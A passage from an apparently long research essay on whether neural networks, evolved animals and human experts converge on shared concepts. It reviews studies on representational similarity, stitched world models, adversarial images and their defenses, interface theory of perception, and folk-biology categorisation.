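The original comparison used only 1,024 items, and in a collection that small, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Both networks may match a photograph of a car to another car because there are few cars to choose from. With millions of items, the vision network may pick a different car seen from the same angle, while the language model picks the same make of car seen from any angle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) by enlarging the collection. For one vision network and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

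Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to a change of scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer to the original. They and Koepke and colleagues differ largely in emphasis, since Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at one per hundred items. The networks agree on large neighbourhoods but not on small ones. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, going from 256 to 16,384 pictures cut the typical overlap between vision and language networks by about 90%, and that between two vision networks by somewhat more than half. The overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random weights hardly changed.

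Koepke and colleagues then looked for what the networks share, using photographs in labelled categories and captions of up to 500 words. Vision and language networks reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks by CKA, but only 51–58% by a stricter measure that compares the order of all the distances. Most of the agreement came from the three strongest directions of activity, and adding weaker ones reduced it. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail in the text does not seem to explain the whole gap.

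They also repeated the original test with 55 language models. Recent models improved on tests of reasoning and general knowledge without becoming more similar to the vision networks, but the earlier trend partly continued on tests of common sense and text prediction.

Agreement on broad categories matters more for the natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement on which two cars are most alike, because networks could share the concept "car" even if they order individual cars differently. Both networks may even represent a car's make and angle, and differ only in which is more prominent. But Koepke and colleagues note that we would expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to share broad categories anyway, so the agreement doesn't show that the categories come from the world's structure.

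### World models with different vision systems

Networks may also look alike because they receive similar inputs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, the August 2026 study of predictors attached to different vision systems, tested this possibility. The predictors all had the same six-layer transformer design, and each learned to make predictions in one of five simulated tasks. After one pass through the training data, two predictors were usually less similar to each other than their vision systems were. By the tenth pass, predictors with transformer-based vision systems had often become more similar again. They generally had not become more like their own vision systems, so the later similarity probably came from learning to predict.

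The predictor that stayed different used ResNet, a convolutional vision system. It planned much worse in most tasks, but in a simple maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the four predictors that used DINOv2, a transformer-based system. Poor performance therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. We also can't be sure that the convolutional design explains it, because ResNet was the only convolutional system tested and it passed its output to the predictor in a different format.

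The researchers then stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and used the combined predictor to plan. The vision systems were DINOv2; SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. On their own, the three predictors succeeded in 100%, 100% and 88% of attempts in the maze, and in 90%, 86% and 56% in a harder task with a wall.

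| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in the maze | Success with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

In the maze, every combination could still plan fairly well. In the wall task, DINOv2 and SigLIP were partly interchangeable in both directions, but stitching failed when the MAE predictor came first. The researchers suggest that its early layers lack information needed for planning, but that cannot be the whole explanation because the complete MAE predictor solved the task more than half the time. Its early layers may contain the information in a form that the connecting layers could not translate.

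None of these predictors received a reward during training. Each learned to predict the output of its own vision system, and a separate planner searched for actions that would bring the predicted output close to the vision system's output for a goal image. The study therefore varied the learners' senses while keeping their purpose nearly the same.

### Pictures altered to mislead a network

All the comparisons so far use ordinary pictures and captions. Two classifiers can agree on nearly all of these and still draw a category's boundaries in different places. Researchers can search for the disagreements directly. They calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a network's score for a wrong label, make the most effective changes, and repeat. The result is an *adversarial image*, which looks unchanged to a person but which the network labels as something else.

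*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) treats adversarial images as evidence of a subtle mismatch between human and machine categories. People and networks agree on typical photographs, on noisy ones and increasingly on unfamiliar ones, but someone who looks for a disagreement will find it. Adversarial images made for one network often fool others, including networks of different designs, but do not fool people to a comparable degree. Networks therefore seem to share some features that people don't use, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis would predict.

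A network fooled by an adversarial image may still have the human concept. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when they altered a picture of a dog until a network called it a car, the middle layers still responded mostly as they would to a dog. In the terms used for A and B, "dog" was still recoverable, but the final decision did not depend on it in the right way.

They suspected that part of the mismatch comes from training on still, sharp pictures, since people see objects from many distances, with constant small eye movements and varying blur. They gave the network four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise and small shifts. They also combined the predictions of several layers, using a rule that stops any one layer from dominating. When they altered pictures to raise the score of another label, the changes often looked to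 a person like the object that label names. They reported that the network resisted a standard set of attacks on 72% of pictures from a collection with ten categories and on 48% from one with a hundred. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

Most of this resistance disappeared under stronger attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network from the published code. Its random noise and its rule for combining layers made the score change so erratically that the original attacks could not find the most harmful direction. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a simple average, averaged over the noise, built adversarial images for this smoother network and tried them on the original. Accuracy fell from 62% under the original attacks to 11% on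 one set of pictures, and from 48% to 14% on the other. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89% and 64%.

After the network was trained at several resolutions, large changes that raised its score for "cat" looked like a cat to people. The training did much less to make the network hard to fool, and tiny changes could still make it mislabel most pictures. Zhang and colleagues thus showed that a network whose adversarial images make sense to people is not necessarily hard to fool, contrary to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's hypothesis.

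Adversarial images are a more demanding test of whether we can rely on shared concepts than average similarity is. A system that searches hard for situations its own network labels "safe" could find the rare cases where its concept differs from ours. But people and image classifiers differ in design, experience and goals, so we can't tell from adversarial images which of these differences is responsible.

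### What the compared networks already share

One philosophical objection is that a similarity score between two networks may not establish what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the underlying problem, which comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. The state could represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "dog, or horse in bad light". Its correlations with the world fit both descriptions. If two networks shared this state and its correlations, even a perfect similarity score would not determine which description is right.

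On one influential view, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, which depends on its history and on how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren therefore doubt that we can assess what a network represents apart from any task, and recommend tracing how its parts use a state and how that use contributes to success or failure. Their argument supports testing concepts by intervention. It also makes the goal part of the definition of a representation, so part of the goal-relative view would be true by definition. Whether agents with different rewards sort situations into the same groups would still be an empirical question.

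Comparing the networks in these studies cannot settle that question because their goals are so similar. A language model learns to predict text on almost every subject. Vision networks learn to fill in missing parts of pictures, match pictures with captions or name what pictures show. These objectives all reward a network for keeping a lot of information about what its data contain. So the goal-relative view would also predict that these networks have similar concepts, just as two of Grimm's learners would agree if both were trained by maximum likelihood.

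The data are also similar. People chose what to photograph and what to write about, and the captions that link images to text already divide the world into human categories. Most of the networks are transformers. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, so the field may be producing similar networks even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

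Sorting existing networks by objective doesn't isolate the objective's effect. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision networks by objective, training data, design and size. It links the objective to how consistently the similarities between networks carry over from one set of images to another, but notes that the four attributes often go together. If most networks with one objective also have more data or a different design, their similarity could come from the objective, the data or the design.

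The original study comes closest to testing a change of goal with CLIP, a family of vision networks that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP networks agreed with language models more than other vision networks did, but they agreed less after further training to sort photographs into a fixed list of categories. This further training narrowed the objective, but it also changed the training data. Under all the main views, a narrower task can make a network's concepts less like those of a general one, so even this result does not favour any of them.

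## Evolved perception and human categories

Biologists and psychologists have the same dispute about animals and people. Natural selection takes the place of reward, since it favours animals whose behaviour leaves more offspring. Many vision scientists think it therefore favours *veridical* perception, which represents the world accurately. The psychologist Donald Hoffman's *interface theory of perception* holds instead that evolution tunes perception to reproductive success, and that what an animal perceives may be nothing like the world around it. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a folder icon is useful even though the computer's memory contains nothing like a folder.

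One of Hoffman's examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, apparently because the glass resembles a female's shiny wing cases. He takes this as a sign that the beetle's perception relies on a shortcut. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, mentions Cohen's reply that the beetle may be correctly perceiving a shiny brown surface. Most of the debate avoids the question of what an animal is perceiving by using a simple definition, on which perception is accurate if it preserves an order that exists in the world, such as from less of something to more.

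### Perceiving payoff instead of quantity

In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) point out that payoffs often peak at an intermediate amount. For example, too little or too much oxygen is fatal. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate the argument with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. Suppose the pools have salt levels from 1 to 11, and laying eggs in them earns 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 points, respectively. The frog sees every pool as either red or green and has to choose between two pools with different salt levels. It chooses the pool whose colour has the higher average payoff, or picks at random if both pools look the same.

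A frog that always picks at random earns 10.2 points on average. If its colours preserve the order of the salt levels, the best it can do is see levels 1 to 3 as red and the rest as green, which earns 12.0. A frog that sees levels 4 to 8 as green and everything else as red earns 13.9. It can tell by colour which pools are good for eggs, but the freshest and saltiest pools look the same to it.

The accurate frog loses only because it has so few colours. With a different colour for each level, it would always choose the better pool and score 14.9. Blackwell's theorem implies that extra distinctions never lower the best possible score, and *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for every grouping of a four-state world. Perceiving payoff can therefore beat perceiving quantity when an animal has to leave something out, or when extra distinctions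 use energy.

### What the "fitness beats truth" theorem compares

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues turned Hoffman's argument into a theorem about two strategies. Both use the same signals to work out how probable each state of the world is. The "truth" strategy keeps only the most probable state for each signal and compares the payoffs of those states. The "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all possible states, weighted by probability.

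In their example, an animal chooses between two signals, each of which could come from any of three foods:

| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 8% | 69% | 23% | 5.0 |
| Second signal | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.6 |

The truth strategy takes the first signal to mean the food worth 4 and the second to mean the food worth 3, so it chooses the first and earns 5.0 on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses the second and earns 6.6. According to the theorem, if payoffs and prior probabilities are random and there are n signals, the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is one in three with four signals and 98% with a hundred.

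The theorem supports less than its name suggests. The winning strategy needs the probability of every state of the world and keeps all of this information until it acts. The "truth" strategy loses because it uses only the most likely state. Both strategies also sort the world into the same signals, so the theorem does not show which groupings evolve. The formula treats the signals that the two strategies rank highest as unrelated, although they should often be the same when similar states have similar payoffs.

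*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* bears more directly on concepts. It proves that as the number of states and possible payoffs grows, the share of payoff functions that preserve an order in the world falls towards zero. For example, if each of the frog's eleven salt levels could have any whole-number payoff from 0 to 20, the payoff would never fall as the salt rises in only about one in four million assignments. The share of payoff functions that preserve the structures involved in perceiving rotation and movement also falls towards zero. *Interfacing consciousness* relies on this result to claim that the probability that an apple exists independently of its observer is almost certainly zero.

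But this way of counting gives every assignment of payoffs equal weight, and in nearly all of them the payoffs vary randomly from one level to the next. As Berke and colleagues note, an animal in such a world would have no use for perceiving salt. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems also applies here. Counting every possible goal tells us little about the goals that actually occur.

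### Fixed perception and changing goals

Suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, which live only in pools at levels 1 to 4 and are worth 30 points. The colouring that was best for eggs earns 13.4 points on this task, because it gives fresh pools the same colour as very salty ones. A frog that sees levels 1 to 4 as red and the rest as green earns 18.5. It earns less from its eggs, 11.6 instead of 13.9, but its total for the two tasks is 30.1, compared with 27.3 for the egg colouring. When the frog has both goals, a colouring that preserves the order of the salt levels therefore beats the one tuned to eggs.

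Berke and colleagues tested this idea by simulating evolution. Each run began with 1,000 agents that saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green, assigned at random. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices among 2 to 11 items. The payoffs could change between choices. The agent always knew the current payoffs and chose the colour that was better under them, but it could not change which amounts looked red or green. Agents that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their parent's colours with occasional mutations. The payoffs never only rose or only fell as the amount increased, because an agent that perceived payoff would then also perceive the order of the amounts.

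After 1,500 generations, the researchers checked whether the most common colouring in each run preserved the order of the amounts. With one goal, it did in only 8% of runs, much as Hoffman's theory predicts. The share rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Only about 1% of all possible colourings preserve the order, so a share of 97% is very unlikely to arise by chance.

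The number of goals mattered less than how different they were. In a second set of simulations, with only two goals, accurate perception won in 10% of runs when the two sets of payoffs were nearly identical, in 91% when they overlapped by about half, and in every run when they overlapped by about a tenth. Accurate perception therefore needed many goals to win in the first set partly because the goals were drawn at random, which made many of them similar.

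Martínez had found a similar effect in a model based on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. The model beetle has four signals for the strength of a smell. When the payoff had a single peak at a middling strength, the beetle earned 0.67 with signals that followed the payoff and 0.48 with the best order-preserving signals. When the best smell was weak on dark trees and strong on light ones, it earned 0.66 with order-preserving signals and 0.44 with the best payoff-based signals. But only the beetle with order-preserving signals could adjust its response to the bark, which probably explains part of its advantage. Berke and colleagues gave all their agents this flexibility.

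### Replies on both sides

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh suggested that an animal with many goals might perceive the world more accurately, but they saw "no principled reason" to expect this and called for detailed models. The manuscript of *Fitness Beats Truth* argues that changing payoffs don't affect the theorem, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. This is true of two strategies that share their signals, but it doesn't answer the simulations, in which every agent makes the best use of its signals and evolution selects the signals themselves.

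A better reply is that perception changes with the goal, so that a pool looks different to a frog laying eggs than to a hungry one. Berke and colleagues accept that their argument fails if this happens. They cite evidence that goals do not change what people see, such as visual illusions that persist after the viewer learns the truth, but acknowledge that psychologists still disagree about this. They also expect perception to specialise in an animal that has more separate perceptual dimensions than tasks, because it can devote a dimension to each task.

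Learning adds another reason for accurate perception. In *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, Hummel argued that an animal does better if it can see that 100 gallons of water is more than 50 and learns when to choose 50. Hoffman and colleagues replied in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that no form of accurate perception in their simulations could compete with perception tuned well enough to payoffs. But according to Berke and colleagues, those simulations always used a single set of payoffs, so the simulations did not test Hummel's point. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci et al. found that partly accurate perception does better once the model includes changes in the environment.

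Anderson raises another objection, which applies even to an animal that only has to keep one quantity near an ideal level. If the animal perceives only how good the present level is, it can tell that the level is wrong but not whether it is too high or too low.

### Accurate enough for the tasks at hand

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general result that covers both sides' findings. An animal has one fixed way of turning states of the world into signals, and has to estimate from the signal what a state is worth for each of many tasks. The cost of giving two states a and b the same signal depends on

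σ²(a, b) = average over tasks of (f(a) − f(b))²

where f(a) is what state a is worth for a given task. If this is zero, the animal can merge the two states for free. Otherwise merging them always has a cost. With enough signals, the best perception therefore keeps exactly those distinctions that matter for at least some of the tasks.

For a frog that only lays eggs, levels 3 and 9 are worth the same, so it loses nothing by merging them. If it looks for larvae half the time, σ² for this pair rises to 450, and the frog has to tell apart ten groups of pools instead of six. But levels 5 and 7 are still worth the same for both tasks, so the frog can merge them even though it has to distinguish both from level 6. More tasks force the frog to keep more distinctions, but they don't guarantee that it will perceive the order of the levels correctly. Dalla Riva calls this kind of perception ecologically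 veridical, and it is accurate only relative to the animal's range of tasks.

The position is close to that of an agent in Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, which has to store information before it knows which game it will play. It also helps explain why the simulations only partly support the natural abstraction hypothesis. With 2,000 goals, 82% of agents in the final generations divided the 11 amounts into either the lowest five and highest six or the lowest six and highest five. Separate populations thus arrived at almost the same two concepts. But their goals came from a single distribution and all concerned the same quantity, so we would also expect the populations to agree if the goal-relative view were correct.

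### How three kinds of expert sort trees

People are flexible agents of the kind these models describe, and some have jobs that give them different reasons to think about the same things. In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (1997), Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran compared taxonomists, landscapers and parks maintenance workers. The experts sorted the same trees into groups and then reasoned about which trees would share an unfamiliar property.

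The taxonomists and maintenance workers both relied on the trees' physical features but weighted them differently. The landscapers sorted by practical concerns, such as how useful a tree would be in a planting scheme. So far, this is what the goal-relative view predicts.

In the reasoning task, taxonomists and maintenance workers generally expected trees that they had grouped together to share new properties. The landscapers reasoned more as if botanical relatedness mattered and did not follow their own groups, which brought their inferences closer to those of the other experts. The genus, the level of "oak" or "maple", was especially important.

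The landscapers evidently had at least two ways of grouping trees and used the one that suited the question. A study with only the sorting task would have missed this. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999), in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize*, argue more generally that categorising is only one of several things people do with concepts. It also makes sense that the landscapers grouped trees differently in the two tasks, because no way of sorting trees into piles is wrong, but someone who expects unrelated trees to share a hidden property will often make bad predictions. As in the box of gas, the world constrains groupings most when they have to support predictions.

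People who draw the same inferences can still differ in other ways. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices how good an example of a tree each of 48 trees was. Neither group gave its highest ratings to average trees, those most similar to the rest, though we might expect these to be the best examples. The experts rated tall trees higher and weedy ones lower, while the novices rated familiar ones higher. Two people can therefore agree on what counts as a tree but organise the category around different examples.

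### Categories made for a purpose

Landscapers' groups resemble what the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou called *goal-derived categories*. In work published in the 1980s, he studied categories such as "things to take from a burning house", which might include children, jewellery and photograph albums. The members have little in common except that they serve the same goal. Yet people can judge which members are better examples, as they can with birds or furniture. The best examples tend to be closest to an ideal for the goal, rather than the most average. The best example of a diet food has as few calories as possible, even if most diet foods have more.

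Goal-derived categories show that people can form a new concept whenever they need one for a goal, so no version of the natural abstraction hypothesis can cover all human concepts. However, people build these categories from concepts they already have. Someone deciding what to save from a fire already knows what children and photograph albums are. The categories therefore fit the defence of the hypothesis that agents with different goals select and combine concepts from a shared set.

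That defence is weaker if the stock of concepts itself depends on goals. *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts* (De Benedetto, 2024) argues that several important scientific concepts, including force, gene and hardness, have more in common with "clothes for the winter" than with "dog" or "tree". For example, engineers and geologists measure hardness by testing whether a material resists scratching, resists denting or makes a small hammer bounce, depending on what they need to know, and these tests can rank materials differently. All three properties are real, but a person's goal determines which one they mean by "hardness". This challenges the claim that natural concepts form a small, discrete set more than the claim that the world constrains them.

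### Plants and animals across cultures

The strongest evidence for shared human concepts comes from *folk biology*, the study of how ordinary people understand plants and animals. *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross) cites anthropological research suggesting that all societies classify living things in similar ways. People typically recognise broad groups, such as trees and birds, and narrower kinds within them, such as oaks and robins.

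The narrower level seems to matter particularly in reasoning. Many urban Americans know so little about nature that "tree" comes to mind more readily than "oak". But when researchers asked which groups of living things would share an unfamiliar property, Americans and the Itza' Maya of Guatemala both treated kinds like oaks and robins as especially informative. Experience had a secondary effect, shifting the preferred level slightly toward broader groups for the Americans and narrower ones for the Maya, who know the forest well. This fits Wentworth's expectation that natural concepts are discrete, at least for living things, where species and genera often have clear gaps between them.

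People who grouped species similarly did not always reason about them in the same way. When American bird experts, American students and Itza' Maya sorted birds from both regions, their groups were broadly similar, with some systematic differences. In other studies, people compared pairs of species affected by a disease and judged which pair's disease would spread further. American students usually chose the pair whose species differed more from each other. The Maya often chose the more similar pair, and explained their choices by habitat, range or feeding habits. For example, two very different species might be unlikely to catch the same disease, while close relatives in different habitats could carry it further.

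Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Expertise and category-based induction*, gave similar problems to American landscapers, taxonomists and parks workers to see whether knowledge, rather than culture, could explain such answers. These experts also often reasoned about how diseases spread, which suggests that knowledge can explain them. People who know more about the world can therefore use much the same groups in different ways. For this reason, Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, warn against treating students in industrialised societies as typical of people in general.

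None of these comparisons isolates the effect of goals. Taxonomists and landscapers differ in training as well as in jobs, so their sorting may reflect what they have learned rather than what they want. Maya farmers and American students differ in language, surroundings and experience. But all these people have human senses and brains, and they share most of their needs, such as eating, avoiding danger and dealing with other people. Both main views therefore predict broad agreement among them. Medin, Lynch and Solomon (2000), in *Are There Kinds of Concepts?*, add that past research dealt almost entirely with concepts of objects. Plants and animals come in kinds with many related features, so we would expect people to agree most about them.

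*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), which discusses bees and bats, argues that an animal's internal model of space must have nearly the same geometry as real space. For example, a straight line in the world must be nearly straight in the model. If that is right, animals with very different brains and senses should share some spatial concepts whatever they are looking for, because nearly all of them have to navigate. This would be a biological case of the shared-subgoal argument, although it rests on what navigation requires rather than on a direct comparison of the animals' internal maps.
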